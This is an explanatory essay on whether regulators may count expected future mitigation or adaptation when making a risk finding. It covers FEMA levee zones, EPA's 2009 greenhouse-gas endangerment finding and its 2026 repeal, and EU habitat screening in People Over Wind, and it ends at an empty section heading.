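# Whether anticipated future mitigation can lower a regulatory finding of risk

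## What does it mean to count mitigation that has not happened yet?

Many laws that protect people or nature work in two steps. First, an official decides whether something (a pollutant, a dam, a child's toy, a piece of software) is dangerous enough to trigger legal duties or further scrutiny. This decision is a finding of risk. The second step is to choose a response, which may be a ban, a limit, a warning label, or little or no action.

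Risks often change while officials are assessing them. A company announces a new filter, a ministry budgets for a flood barrier, or residents move uphill. These are all forms of mitigation, meaning any measure that lowers the likelihood or severity of a harm (climate lawyers often reserve the word for cuts in emissions). The question is whether officials may find a lower risk today because they expect mitigation later. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) answered no in its *Endangerment and Cause or Contribute Findings for Greenhouse Gases* (2009). It repealed those findings in February 2026, as the National Law Review reported in *EPA Pulls Trigger on Greenhouse Gas Regulatory Rollbacks* (2026). EU officials face a similar question when they decide which AI models pose "systemic risk".

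### A half-built levee

American flood insurance is an everyday example. FEMA, the US government's emergency management agency, maps the land that has a 1 percent chance of flooding in any given year. Over a thirty-year mortgage, the chance of at least one flood is about 26 percent. A homeowner with a mortgage on that land generally has to buy flood insurance, and new buildings there have to meet minimum standards.

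Now suppose the town starts building a levee, an earth bank that will keep the river out once it is complete. When construction is far enough along, FEMA relabels the neighbourhood Zone A99. The owner then pays the premium that would apply if the levee were already finished, but the requirements to buy insurance and follow minimum building rules remain. In an older policy index, the National Flood Insurance Program (NFIP) still described such land as an area of special flood hazard and treated the levee as complete only "for insurance rating purposes".

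The planned levee therefore changes part of the response, what the owner pays, but not the finding that the house can flood. This matters because forecasts about levees can be wrong. If FEMA had instead taken the neighbourhood off the flood map when the town voted for the project, owners could have dropped their policies at once. If the money then ran out, the river could flood uninsured houses, and nobody would have had a duty to prevent that. With the finding still in place, the same mistake costs the insurance programme some premium income, which is a much smaller harm.

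FEMA allows the lower premium only if the project meets the conditions in *Rates based on a flood protection system involving Federal funds*, in the eCFR (the government's online edition of federal regulations). The full cost of the project must be authorised. Public bodies must have appropriated at least 60 percent of that cost, and at least 50 percent must already have been spent. Every critical feature must be under construction and half complete, and the town must not have caused any delay. Each year a local official must certify that the project's local sponsors are not holding it up and are making a good-faith effort to finish. If all work stops, the town must tell FEMA, which then redraws the map on the basis that the levee does not adequately reduce the hazard.

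These conditions are demanding, but they can overstate progress. A feature counts as "half complete" when builders have spent half of its estimated budget, so a levee that runs over budget can meet that definition before half the work is done.

### Risk before and after measures

The levee example involves both unmitigated risk, which is the risk if nobody took any measures in response to it, and residual risk, which is the risk that remains after mitigation. Many organisations call unmitigated risk "inherent" risk. The State of Tennessee uses that term in *Inherent vs. Residual Risk*, a short guide that compares an organisation's controls to a water filter, with a large pool of inherent risk above it and a smaller pool of residual risk below.

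Tennessee defines residual risk as the level left after the "development and implementation" of a response. The definition requires implementation, and a control that exists only in a plan has not reduced any risk. An official who subtracts a planned control from the unmitigated risk is therefore forecasting residual risk, and that forecast can be wrong in ways that a measurement of a working control cannot.

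Ordinary risk management separates assessment from treatment in much the same way. Under *The Orange Book*, the UK government's risk guidance for public bodies, officials estimate a risk from its likelihood and consequences, compare the result with the amount of risk the organisation is willing to bear, and then select a treatment. Whoever proposes a treatment must also name the people accountable for it, the resources, the expected dates and the indicators that would give early warning of failure. The guidance acknowledges that the steps are iterative in practice. That is harmless for a department managing its own affairs, since it can reassess the risk next month. Errors in a regulator's finding are more serious because the finding can impose or remove legal duties, and an official who has declared something safe may have no further occasion to check.

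Almost nobody has observed unmitigated risk, because accident records come from settings where controls were already running. *Inherently Confusing*, an article from the safety consultancy Risktec, describes how an analyst studying lifting equipment can gather data on how often a wire rope or hoist brake fails, before giving any credit for controls, instead of asking how often loads have fallen. Risktec also complains, fairly, that risk standards leave the two terms undefined and that people use them inconsistently. This matters legally because somebody has to decide whether the "unmitigated" version of a chemical plant is the plant with its existing safety equipment or an imaginary plant with none. Two honest officials can disagree about a finding only because they made that choice differently.

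### Who is supposed to act

Four kinds of measure might reduce the danger from a tank of toxic solvent at the edge of a town. An official has quite different evidence about each.

A concrete wall that already surrounds a tank is a control already in place. An inspector can test it and look at how it performed in the last spill. Few people object to counting it in a risk assessment, and they mostly disagree about how well it works.

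The company also says that it will fit leak detectors next year. This is a control planned by the party that creates the risk. The company knows more than anyone about whether the detectors will be installed, and it has the money and authority to install them. But it also gains from sounding confident, because a finding of risk would be against its interests. A regulator can make the promise more reliable by making it legally binding. The company would then face penalties for failing to install the detectors, though this would not ensure that they work.

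The county plans to build a fire station nearby with a chemical response team. Controls expected from government depend on votes, budgets and elections. The company cannot ensure the station is built, however sincere it is, and the county may lose interest in building it once the regulator has declared the tank safe.

Finally, the residents may learn to shut their windows when a siren sounds, or they may move away. These are forms of adaptation, which means changes by people or society that reduce the damage from a danger without removing its source. Adaptation here would depend on thousands of households that have promised nothing, and the burden would fall on the people the tank endangers. It also acts on a different part of the risk. EPA observed that adaptation to climate change can soften the effects of sea level rise but does not change how far the sea rises.

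These measures differ in who must act, what that person gains by not acting, and whether anyone can check, so ranking them by trustworthiness alone is not enough. People who live beside a tank will almost certainly do something when they smell solvent, whereas a company's detailed plan can still fall through even with a signed contract.

### The arithmetic of a promise

A small formula helps to keep the parts separate. It is an illustration, and no regulator discussed here is under a duty to use it:

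residual risk = p × h × (1 − q × e)

Here p is the likelihood of the harm, h is its size, q is the chance that somebody carries out the measure in time, and e is the share of the harm it prevents once in place. Lawyers would discuss q as certainty of implementation and e as certainty of effectiveness.

Suppose the tank has a 2 percent chance of a serious leak in a given year (p = 0.02), and a leak would injure 1,000 people (h = 1,000). The unmitigated risk is 0.02 × 1,000 = 20 expected injuries a year. If the law treats anything above 5 as dangerous, that risk is four times the threshold.

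The company now promises detectors that would prevent 90 percent of the harm, so e = 0.9. If the detectors are certain to arrive (q = 1), the residual risk is 20 × 0.1 = 2, which is below the threshold of 5. If they have an even chance of arriving (q = 0.5), the risk is 20 × 0.55 = 11, more than twice the threshold. The risk falls to 5 only if q × e is at least 0.75, so with e = 0.9, q must be at least 0.83. If the detectors would prevent less than three quarters of the harm, the risk stays above 5 even if they are certain to arrive.

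The required certainty also rises with the unmitigated risk, so promised mitigation is least able to lower a finding when the risk is greatest. If the chance of a leak were 10 percent instead of 2, the unmitigated risk would be 100, and q × e would have to reach 0.95.

In some respects, the formula makes promised mitigation look better than it is. No town would actually face a risk of 11, which is the average of 2, the risk if the detectors arrive, and 20, the risk if they do not. A measure with q = 0.85 passes the test, at about 4.7, even though it leaves a 15 percent chance that the town will live with a risk of 20 and no legal protection against it. Whether that is acceptable depends on how easily the regulator can reverse course, which the formula leaves out.

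Timing is another difficulty. Over ten years, the unmitigated tank produces 200 expected injuries. Detectors that work from the first day cut this to 20, but detectors that start working after three years cut it only to 74, because 60 of those injuries are expected before they start. Even a sincere promise that is fully kept can fail to prevent most of the harm if the mitigation starts late enough.

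Mitigation can also increase harm. FEMA warns that when a levee fails, the damage, including loss of life, may be greater than if the levee had never been built. In that case e is negative, and a higher q increases the risk. FEMA's procedure treats q and e separately. It uses the budget and construction milestones as proxies for q. The area leaves the high-hazard category only after the town certifies that the levee is complete and FEMA checks e by confirming that the levee adequately reduces the flood hazard.

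The most awkward problem is that q may depend on the finding itself. Suppose the company would almost certainly fit the detectors if the law required it to (q = 0.95), but has only an even chance of doing so otherwise (q = 0.5). If the official makes a finding of risk, the company must fit the detectors and probably will, so the expected risk is about 2.9. That is under the threshold, which makes the finding look unnecessary. But without the finding there is no duty, and the risk rises to 11, which is over the threshold again. To avoid this circularity, the threshold has to be tied in advance to a particular risk. Choosing which one is a decision about what the law means, and measuring the tank can't settle it.

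### How American courts review a finding

In the United States, courts often review that choice. *Scope of review*, a section of the U.S. Code's general statute on agency procedure, directs courts to decide "all relevant questions of law" and set aside agency "action, findings, and conclusions" that are arbitrary or capricious. A court starts with the text of the particular statute the agency is acting under. Bolinder (2026) argues that a court may not reach the arbitrary-and-capricious test until it has found the agency's grant of authority and determined its extent.

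The classic account of that test is Justice White's opinion in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm* (1983), and Pierce (2026) still sets it out in the same terms. An agency fails if it relies on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider, or if it entirely ignores an important aspect of the problem. It also fails if its explanation contradicts the evidence or is too implausible. An official therefore relies on a forbidden factor by counting promised measures that the statute excludes from the finding, and misses an important aspect of the problem by ignoring measures that the statute makes relevant.

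The facts of *State Farm* also show how quickly a forecast of company behaviour can prove wrong. In 1977 the federal road safety agency required new cars to protect passengers automatically. It assumed that makers would fit airbags in 60 percent of cars and automatic seatbelts in the other 40, and it estimated that such devices could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year. By 1981 the makers planned automatic belts for roughly 99 percent of cars, and most of those belts could easily be detached and left that way. The agency concluded that it could no longer predict much benefit and scrapped the rule. The Supreme Court held that the agency had not adequately explained why those plans justified abandoning the requirement, and added that an agency must give a reasoned analysis when it reverses itself. The Court did not forbid the agency to take the industry's plans into account.

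Until recently, agencies had more freedom over the legal question. Under a doctrine named after the 1984 case *Chevron*, judges had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (2024). An agency could even change its reading and still claim deference. The Supreme Court ended this deference in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now find the best reading themselves. They may learn from the agency's view, especially if the agency adopted it when the statute was new and has kept it since, but that view does not bind them.

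So judges now decide whether the factor (1 − q × e) belongs in a finding. The values of q and e remain largely matters of fact and forecast, on which judges still defer to the agency. But Congress sometimes leaves the first choice to the agency too, for instance by telling it to do what is "appropriate" or "reasonable", and the Supreme Court accepted that such statutes give agencies discretion. A judge then decides where that discretion ends and whether the agency reasoned its way to a decision within it.

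## Why did the US climate finding of 2009 leave out adaptation, and does that still hold?

The 2009 finding rests on one sentence of the Clean Air Act, the main US statute on air pollution. Under section 202(a)(1), the EPA Administrator "shall" set emission standards for any pollutant from new motor vehicles or their engines that the Administrator judges to cause or contribute to air pollution that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public ...". EPA therefore has to judge whether some kind of air pollution is dangerous and whether new vehicles add to it. If it answers yes to both, it has to set standards.

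The sentence does not mention adaptation. But Congress defined effects on "welfare" to include crops, water, property, economic values and personal comfort, and people protect all of these by adapting, as when farmers switch crops or cities build sea walls. Whether EPA must predict such responses before it can call the pollution dangerous depends on what "endanger" means and on why Congress put the finding ahead of the standards.

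### What "endanger" meant before climate change

Judges had already argued over the word "endanger" in a case about leaded petrol. In 1973 EPA ordered a cut in the lead content of petrol because lead from exhausts posed a "significant risk of harm" to people in cities, especially children. The Ethyl Corporation, which sold a lead additive, sued. The Clean Air Act then let EPA act against fuel emissions that "will endanger" health, and the company said this required proof that harm was occurring or at least probable. The US Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit (the D.C. Circuit), which reviews national rules under the Act, disagreed in *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976). The judges observed that a town endangered by a hurricane may still "emerge from the danger completely unscathed".

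The judges described danger as consisting of "reciprocal elements of risk and harm", so either a small chance of a terrible harm or a large chance of a lesser one can amount to danger. In the formula for the leaking tank this is p × h, and the judges accepted a low p where h was high. In 1977 Congress relied heavily on their decision when it replaced "endangers" in section 202(a) with the present wording. According to the legislative history EPA quotes, the purpose was "to assure that regulatory action can effectively prevent harm before it occurs".

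The hurricane example seems to favour leaving responses out of the finding, since a town that boards up its windows in time was still in danger when the forecasters issued their warning. That may read too much into the example, because the judges were explaining why EPA did not have to wait for injuries, and nobody had asked them how to treat precautions.

The judges came closer to the point in a footnote. Ethyl wanted EPA to consider the lead from petrol separately from the lead that people took in from other sources. The judges replied that the extra lead from cars was of "no practical value in determining whether health is endangered", although it helped show whether controls on additives could "fruitfully" attack the problem. A regulation's likely success was therefore relevant to EPA's choice of response but not to its decision about whether people were in danger.

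### Voluntary programmes as a reason not to decide

EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026), the rule that repealed the 2009 finding, traces the dispute over greenhouse gases to 1999, when nineteen environmental organisations petitioned EPA to regulate emissions of four of these gases from new vehicles. EPA refused in 2003. It argued that greenhouse gases were not "air pollutants" under the Clean Air Act, and it gave several policy reasons for not regulating them even if they were.

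The Supreme Court overturned EPA's refusal to regulate greenhouse gases by five votes to four in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007). The D.C. Circuit's *Coalition for Responsible Regulation, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2012) summarises EPA's policy reasons, which were that voluntary federal programmes were already "an effective response" to global warming, that regulation might weaken the President's position in negotiations with developing countries, and that regulating vehicles alone would be inefficient and piecemeal. The Supreme Court called this a "laundry list of reasons not to regulate" and said the reasons had "nothing to do with whether greenhouse gas emissions contribute to climate change". EPA could avoid acting only if it found that the gases did not contribute to climate change or gave a reasonable explanation for not making that judgment.

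In 2003 EPA cited voluntary programmes, which are a kind of mitigation, as a reason for making no finding. It had not estimated how far they would reduce the danger, or concluded that little would remain. The Court rejected EPA's reasoning, but it did not need to decide whether a forecast of mitigation could enter into a finding once EPA made one. Its remark about contributing to climate change also concerns the cause of warming, whereas adaptation affects how much people suffer from it. The Court expressly left open whether policy concerns could influence what EPA did after finding a danger.

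### The question EPA chose in 2009

EPA made its finding in December 2009, after a change of administration. The finding covered six gases together and looked ahead to about 2100, and further for some effects. EPA discussed adaptation and mitigation in about two pages, using "mitigation" in the climate sense of cutting emissions.

EPA expected some "autonomous adaptation", a term used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, for changes that people or ecosystems make without consciously responding to the climate, for instance because markets have shifted. EPA agreed that such changes could make the effects of warming less severe. It also supported planned adaptation, since gases already in the air would go on affecting the climate for decades or centuries. But it held that neither kind of adaptation belonged in the finding.

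The agency then distinguished the risk to health and welfare if nobody acts against the pollution from the risk that will remain if people and society respond in some projected way. In the terms used earlier, these are unmitigated and residual risk. EPA concluded that Congress had asked it to assess the unmitigated risk.

EPA left out adaptation mainly because of how the Clean Air Act is structured. In 1977 Congress put similar wording about danger into several parts of the statute but attached different duties to it. Under some provisions EPA may choose whether to regulate, while under section 202(a) it must. The provisions also differ in how much instruction they give for writing standards. From this pattern, EPA inferred that Congress wanted it to identify a problem before considering how anyone might solve it.

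EPA also argued that a test of residual risk would send a "directionally wrong signal". If two problems would be equally serious without any response, but society looks likely to solve one of them, that one has a lower projected residual risk. EPA would then be less likely to identify it as a problem that needs solving.

EPA also argued that projecting adaptation and mitigation would require judgments outside its competence and unlike any Congress had envisaged. The legislative history of the test mentions science, medicine, chemistry, biology and statistics. EPA would instead have had to predict what local, state and federal governments would enact over several decades, what companies would decide, and how individuals would change their habits. It called these "largely political judgments" or personal ones.

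EPA's argument about competence is weaker than the agency wanted it to be. Its projections of warming already used scenarios of future emissions, which depend on politics, prices and habits just as adaptation does. If EPA could work with a range of emission scenarios, it could presumably work with a range of adaptation scenarios too. Its objection to the added complexity was stronger, because adaptation to heat has little in common with adaptation to floods or crop failure, and the finding dealt with almost every sector of American life.

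EPA's 2009 finding did include some adaptation. Some of the studies it relied on had built autonomous, or unplanned, adaptation into their projections, and EPA noted these cases in its technical document. It also admitted that the research made it hard to separate effects with adaptation from effects without it. The baseline therefore left out planned responses but included unplanned ones where researchers had counted them. That weakens the claim that the finding measured "just the air pollution and its impacts". It also weakens the complaint that EPA ignored adaptation, because the agency still found danger with some adaptation included in the projections.

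### The case for a realistic forecast

Many commenters on the proposed finding argued that EPA should have considered adaptation. The statute concerns what EPA can reasonably anticipate. If the agency has to forecast harm decades ahead, they argued, it also has to forecast the conditions in which the harm would occur. People will have adapted by then, so in their view a forecast that leaves out adaptation describes conditions that will never exist.

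The commenters considered adaptation close to certain. They argued that American life would be very different in 50 or 100 years whatever happened to the climate, and that EPA could use people's responses to past changes as a guide. They said adaptation, from changes in personal behaviour to sea barriers, could make some harms, including harms to health, less likely or less severe, and might even avert what would otherwise count as endangerment. They also accused EPA of inconsistency, because it had considered how species in nature would adapt but refused to do the same for people. They said it was unreasonable, too, to assume that society would do nothing about mitigation.

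Two further arguments favour counting adaptation. First, almost any estimate of risk already depends on ordinary behaviour. An estimate of how much smog people breathe, for example, has to assume how long they spend outdoors, and it seems arbitrary to hold those habits at their present level in a forecast that runs to 2100. Second, a finding under section 202(a)(1) obliges EPA to regulate, so a finding based on harm that people would have avoided anyway may impose costs for little benefit.

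Some commenters wanted EPA to include the costs of regulation in the finding itself. They predicted damage to housing, jobs, food prices and energy supply, and asked EPA to compare the harm from regulating with the harm from not regulating. EPA replied that whether a cure is worse than the illness is a different question from whether there is an illness. This analogy answers the argument about costs fairly well. It is a weaker answer to the argument about adaptation, because a doctor who forecasts the course of an illness considers how the patient's body will fight it.

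EPA acknowledged that the risk it measured "may not reflect the actual conditions in the real world in the future". It argued that a finding is meant to establish whether there is a problem for the government to work on, rather than to forecast what will happen.

### When the forecast depends on the finding

That defence is strongest where the finding itself brings about the mitigation, as with the detectors on the solvent tank. Suppose q is 0.9 if the regulator makes a finding and 0.5 if it does not. A regulator who uses 0.9 forecasts a residual risk of 20 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.9) = 3.8, which is below the threshold of 5, and so makes no finding. But without a finding q is 0.5, so the residual risk is 20 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.5) = 11.

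The regulator's forecast would have been right if it had made a finding, but it relied on the forecast and so did not make one. The unmitigated risk of 20 is a stable thing to measure because it doesn't depend on what the regulator decides.

But the loop appears only if the mitigation depends on the finding. Some adaptation does not. People in a hotter country will buy air conditioners whether or not EPA has declared greenhouse gases dangerous. If the residents near the tank would protect themselves equally well in either case, the regulator can count their precautions without defeating itself:

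| Mitigation | q with a finding | q without a finding | Risk with a finding | Risk without a finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depends on the finding | 0.9 | 0.5 | 3.8 | 11 |
| Happens regardless | 0.9 | 0.9 | 3.8 | 3.8 |

EPA's signal argument is therefore much stronger against planned emission cuts than against autonomous adaptation. The table also suggests a third test, not among EPA's two options, which is how much risk there will be if the regulator makes no finding. This test would count the air conditioners but leave out any measure that only a finding would produce. For the company's detectors it gives a risk of 11, so the regulator makes a finding and the finding stands.

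That compromise is attractive in theory because it answers the demand for realism and avoids the loop. But EPA would have had to sort every sea wall, drought-resistant crop and state climate law into those that would exist without a federal finding and those that would not. Some cities, for example, might plan for floods partly because a national agency has told them the danger is real. Opponents of a finding could also contest much of the sorting in court, and section 202(a)(1) contains no instructions for doing it.

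### What the appeals court held in 2012

States and industry groups challenged the finding in the D.C. Circuit, and three judges upheld it in June 2012. Industry petitioners had argued that EPA had to consider the benefits of activities that emit greenhouse gases, how effective the resulting regulations would be, and society's capacity to adapt to climate change and mitigate it.

The D.C. Circuit held that the statute and *Massachusetts v. EPA* had "foreclosed" the petitioners' arguments. Section 202(a)(1) required EPA to decide only whether the air pollution may reasonably be anticipated to endanger health or welfare, and whether vehicles cause or contribute to it. The court said both questions called for a scientific judgment, while the petitioners' factors concerned only "what might happen" if EPA found endangerment.

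That is plainly right about emission standards, since there would be no standards to evaluate unless EPA first found a danger. It fits adaptation less well. A prediction that people will cope better with heat in 2060 does not depend on EPA's answer, and it is relevant to how badly they will suffer. The judges did not distinguish between adaptation that results from a finding and adaptation that would happen anyway. They also relied on a Supreme Court decision in a case where EPA had refused to make a judgment, although the dispute before them was about what a judgment should take into account. Their conclusion may still be correct, but they gave the commenters' best argument very little attention.

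The judges also rejected the petitioners' argument about consequences. Once EPA regulated greenhouse gases from cars, other parts of the Act would require permits for stationary sources such as factories, including hundreds of thousands of small ones. The petitioners called this absurd. The judges replied that the result, however absurd, was irrelevant to the finding. They noted that Congress had told EPA in the next subsection, section 202(a)(2), to consider compliance costs and available technology when it writes the standards.

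In 2009 EPA called its reading "appropriate and reasonable", which is how an agency describes a reading when it thinks the law gives it a choice. In 2012 the judges recited the *Chevron* rule of deference at the start of their opinion, but on adaptation they held that the text itself settled the matter. The holding therefore did not depend on *Chevron*, and *Loper Bright* does not undercut it. The holding also left EPA with less freedom than the agency had claimed. If the text excludes adaptation, a later Administrator who wants to count it has to overcome the 2012 decision as well as the 2009 finding.

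The full D.C. Circuit declined to rehear the case. Judge Brown dissented, arguing that Congress had designed the Act to address "the harmful effects of poisoned air" on people and their surroundings, and that the panel had read *Massachusetts v. EPA* too broadly. In *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. EPA* (2014), the Supreme Court reversed the part of the decision about permits for stationary sources, holding that greenhouse gases need not count as "air pollutants" in every programme under the Act merely because they fall within the general definition. It left in place the part about the endangerment finding, including the holding on adaptation.

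### The repeal leaves adaptation unanswered

In January 2025 President Trump ordered a review of the finding's legality, and that August EPA published a proposal to repeal it. EPA argued mainly that Congress had never given it authority over global climate change in section 202(a)(1). Under an alternative, scientific argument, EPA would have made a new finding that the evidence did not support the 2009 conclusions, partly on the grounds that many projections had been too pessimistic and had underestimated how far natural processes compensate for the trends. The complaint that EPA had wrongly excluded adaptation was part of this scientific argument.

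EPA received about 572,000 written comments, the largest share of which concerned the scientific alternative. Commenters disagreed about how well people and nature can adapt, and about whether that capacity was relevant. In the final rule of February 2026, EPA dropped the scientific alternative, said it lacked authority under section 202(a)(1) to resolve such questions, and treated comments on them as outside the scope of the rule. The Administrator "continues to harbor concerns" about the science of the 2009 finding, but the repeal does not rest on those concerns.

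In the repeal, EPA discusses adaptation mainly as part of the history of the 2009 finding. It recounts that the 2009 Administrator "began by excluding adaptation" and mitigation, and it repeats the admission that this might not match future conditions. But EPA chose not to decide whether the exclusion was unlawful, so the repeal does not establish that regulators must count expected adaptation.

EPA's legal grounds for the repeal concern other words in the statute. The agency now reads "air pollution" as pollution that threatens health or welfare through local or regional exposure, which excludes gases that do harm by warming the whole planet. It says a finding of danger must concern the same pollution to which American vehicles contribute, without relying on foreign emissions. It also invokes the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear authority from Congress to decide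 matters of vast economic and political significance. Supporters of the repeal can point out that the Supreme Court has twice relied on this doctrine to strike down greenhouse gas rules for stationary sources. Some opponents reply that the doctrine does not apply here because *Massachusetts v. EPA* dealt with vehicles under this same section.

One more ground could affect adaptation indirectly. EPA now says it may not issue a finding on its own, as it did in 2009, and must make one as part of a rulemaking that also sets the standards. Combining the two does not necessarily make it harder to insist that the danger be judged before the response, because an agency can apply a different test to each decision even when it publishes both in one document. From 1965 to 2009, the government issued at least fifteen rules under section 202(a)(1) that combined findings with standards.

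### Why futility is a different argument

EPA also argues in the rule that greenhouse gas standards for American vehicles would make no material difference to global warming. It calls this argument futility, and it is easy to confuse with expected mitigation.

To show this, EPA modelled an extreme case in which every new and existing vehicle in the United States stopped emitting greenhouse gases. Compared with no change in emissions, the average global temperature was about 0.013°C lower in 2050 and 0.037°C lower in 2100, and sea level was about 0.09 centimetres lower in 2050 and 1.4 centimetres lower in 2100. Real standards apply only to new vehicles and do not eliminate emissions, so EPA also halved the effects to represent its most recent standards, from 2024. This reduced the temperature by 0.007°C in 2050 and 0.019°C in 2100, and sea level by 0.7 centimetres in 2100. (The rule gives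 0.005 centimetres for 2050, apparently an error, since half of 0.09 is 0.045.) EPA described these effects as one percent or less of the total projected change.

EPA's futility argument is that the danger will stay much the same whatever EPA does about cars, whereas an argument from expected mitigation would be that the danger will shrink because people will deal with it. In the formula, expected mitigation requires a high q × e, which lowers the residual risk, while futility requires an e close to zero for the regulator's own measure. If a rule prevented only 1 percent of the harm from the solvent tank, the risk would fall from 20 to 19.8, which would not make the tank safe. Futility is therefore a reason to leave a risk alone, but it doesn't support a finding that the risk is low.

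Both arguments would let predictions about a response influence the decision whether there is a danger. EPA rejected both in 2009. Opponents of the finding had claimed that EPA must first show that its standards would remove a substantial part of the danger, citing the word "fruitfully" in *Ethyl*. EPA pointed to the footnote in which the judges had separated the decision about danger from the decision about how to respond. It added that, under such a test, it would have to predict the results of several future rulemakings, perhaps over decades, before it could say whether the public was in danger.

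The D.C. Circuit took the same position in 2012, when it listed "gauging the effectiveness" of future standards among the exercises that do not inform the scientific judgment. Withdrawing the finding on the grounds that standards would be futile therefore conflicts with precedent.

EPA seems to have seen this difficulty, because it uses futility in two other ways. It argues from the tiny effect that Congress must have had local and regional pollution in mind, because Congress would hardly have required expensive standards for a problem they could not noticeably reduce. This is the best version of the argument, and it does not depend on climate change being harmless. EPA also argues that futility makes the standards unreasonable even if the finding is valid, given costs that it puts in the trillions of dollars. That moves the argument to the second step, where *Massachusetts v. EPA* left some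 room for policy. Some commenters replied that the decision requires EPA to ignore the practical effect of its regulations at both steps. The word "shall" is also a problem for EPA here, since Congress ordered standards for any pollutant that meets the test and made no exception for standards with small effects.

Critics can also point to the wording of the statute. Section 202(a)(1) requires only that a source "contribute" to the pollution, while elsewhere in the Act Congress required a "significant" contribution. In 2009 EPA said that American vehicles produced 4.3 percent of the world's annual greenhouse gas emissions, and that every contributor must do its part to avoid a "tragedy of the commons", in which nobody is accountable because everyone's share is small. For example, if a hundred sources each cause 1 percent of a harm, a regulator who considers them one at a time can call every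 rule futile and leave the whole harm in place. In 2026 EPA answered that a worldwide problem of this kind is for Congress to solve.

EPA's comparison is also questionable. The agency compared the effect of 0.037°C in 2100 with the variability in measured global temperature between 2016 and 2025, which was 0.14°C, almost four times as large. The effect would therefore be hard to detect in a single year's reading, but it could still be harmful, because a lasting difference in temperature doesn't cancel out the way yearly ups and downs partly do. EPA used temperature and sea level as proxies for harm to people. A better test would be to estimate the deaths, damage and costs the difference would cause and compare them with the cost of the standards.

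### The case in the D.C. Circuit

EPA published the repeal on 18 February 2026, and legal challenges began the same day. Johansson (2026), in *GHG Standards Repeal*, reports that 17 health and environmental groups filed one petition and 18 young activists filed another, and that environmental groups and Alaska Native tribes filed further challenges in April. The D.C. Circuit is hearing the litigation as case 26-1037.

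The court case over the repeal has moved slowly. *Endangerment Finding Litigation Update* (Menton, 2026) reports that on 22 April the court set dates for preliminary motions and put off scheduling the main arguments until it had ruled on them. Menton, a blogger who supports the repeal, asks whether the court means to stall until a new administration can reverse course in 2029. He thinks two motions filed in May, one of which asked the court to suspend the repeal while the case continues, were probably meant to gain a few months' delay.

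On 29 July a large group of states, cities and environmental organisations asked the court to pause the case for 30 days so that EPA could redo its futility analysis. *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (Menton, 2026) quotes their motion at length. In it, they complain that EPA changed the analysis between the proposal and the final rule. The proposal had relied on a draft report by the Climate Working Group, a since-disbanded panel that the challengers call "a cherry-picked group of climate skeptics". The final rule contained new modelling built on "previously undisclosed methodologies, data, assumptions, and inputs", so the public had no chance to comment on it. EPA says in the rule that commenters submitted climate modelling, that it ran updated models to evaluate their competing claims, and that it did not rely on the Working Group's reports for any part of the final action.

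If the challengers are right about this, they may defeat only the futility argument, because EPA wrote the rule so that each legal ground could support it alone. Johansson reports that the court had issued no final decision by 8 December 2026.

The outcome will decide whether the 2009 finding has any legal force, but the judges may never rule on adaptation. If they strike down the repeal, the finding will return and still exclude adaptation. If they accept EPA's reading of "air pollution", section 202(a)(1) will no longer cover global warming, so adaptation to it will not matter under that section. The 2012 holding could still matter for lead, soot or any other pollutant with local effects, because EPA would apply the same wording about danger to them. EPA could count expected adaptation for those pollutants only if the full D.C. Circuit, the Supreme Court or Congress changed the law.

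## Can promised measures excuse a project from a full assessment?

A finding under section 202(a) obliges EPA to regulate, but many other findings lead only to more study. Before officials allow a wind farm or a housing estate, they often do a screening, a quick check of whether the project needs a full environmental assessment. Full assessments are slow and expensive, so developers tend to promise protective measures at screening, such as silt fences or a ban on work in the nesting season. If officials count these promises, the project may look harmless and nobody carries out the full assessment.

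EU judges have ruled that officials may not count promised mitigation when they screen projects near Europe's protected habitats. Since 1982, American judges have allowed officials to count it under certain conditions.

### A cable and 300 mussels

The River Nore in Ireland is home to the Nore pearl mussel, which can live for 70 to 100 years. By one estimate only 300 adults remained by the late 2010s, down from as many as 20,000 in 1991, and the mussels had reportedly not reproduced since 1970. The cause was silt, which settles on the river bed and starves young mussels of oxygen.

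Coillte, a forestry company that the Irish state owns, wanted to lay a cable to connect a wind farm to the electricity grid. The dispute over that cable produced the CJEU's *People Over Wind and Sweetman* (2018), the leading European judgment on promised measures at screening. (The CJEU is the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court.)

The EU's Habitats Directive sets up two stages. If a project is "likely to have a significant effect" on a protected site, national authorities must first carry out an "appropriate assessment" of its effects there. They may then approve the project only if they have established that it will not harm the site's integrity, with a narrow exception for projects of overriding public interest.

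Consultants hired by Coillte to do the screening wrote that without protective measures the works could release silt into streams along the route, and that silt or concrete reaching the mussels would harm them. They also looked at protective measures. A programme manager then advised Coillte that it needed no full assessment, because the protected sites were some distance away and because of the measures "built into the works design". Coillte, which wanted the cable, was also the public authority for this decision under Irish rules, and it accepted the advice.

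When the Irish planning board approved the wind farm in 2013, it required the developer to stop any silt or other pollutant from entering watercourses. The Irish High Court found that the measures promised for the cable were less strict than that condition.

People Over Wind, an environmental group, and Peter Sweetman, a frequent litigant on planning, challenged Coillte's decision, and the High Court asked the CJEU whether mitigation may count at screening. The CJEU said no. It reasoned that an authority relying on measures to reduce harm presupposes that significant harm is likely without them, and likely significant harm makes an assessment compulsory (paragraph 35). A full and precise analysis of such measures belongs in the assessment itself (paragraph 36). If authorities could do that analysis at screening, the assessment would lose its purpose and developers could get round it (paragraph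 37). Members of the public also have a right to take part in the later procedure, the judges added, and local people may know of errors in the planned measures, such as a silt fence in the wrong field.

Paragraph 35 infers from planned mitigation that a significant effect is likely. This inference mostly works because "likely" has an unusual meaning in this area of law. A risk exists if a significant effect "cannot be excluded on the basis of objective information", and a developer who plans measures against an effect has usually not excluded it. The inference would fail under a law that required, say, a better than even chance of harm, because people also take precautions against harm that is merely possible.

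Paragraph 37 gives the stronger argument because it doesn't depend on the threshold. In terms of the solvent tank formula, the CJEU wanted screening to consider only p × h, the unmitigated risk. Whether the measure will be put in place (q) and whether it will work (e) are questions for the full assessment, where scientists and the public can examine them. The judgment doesn't imply that the silt fences would have failed. The cable may well have been harmless, but only a full assessment could establish that.

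### What may count in the full assessment

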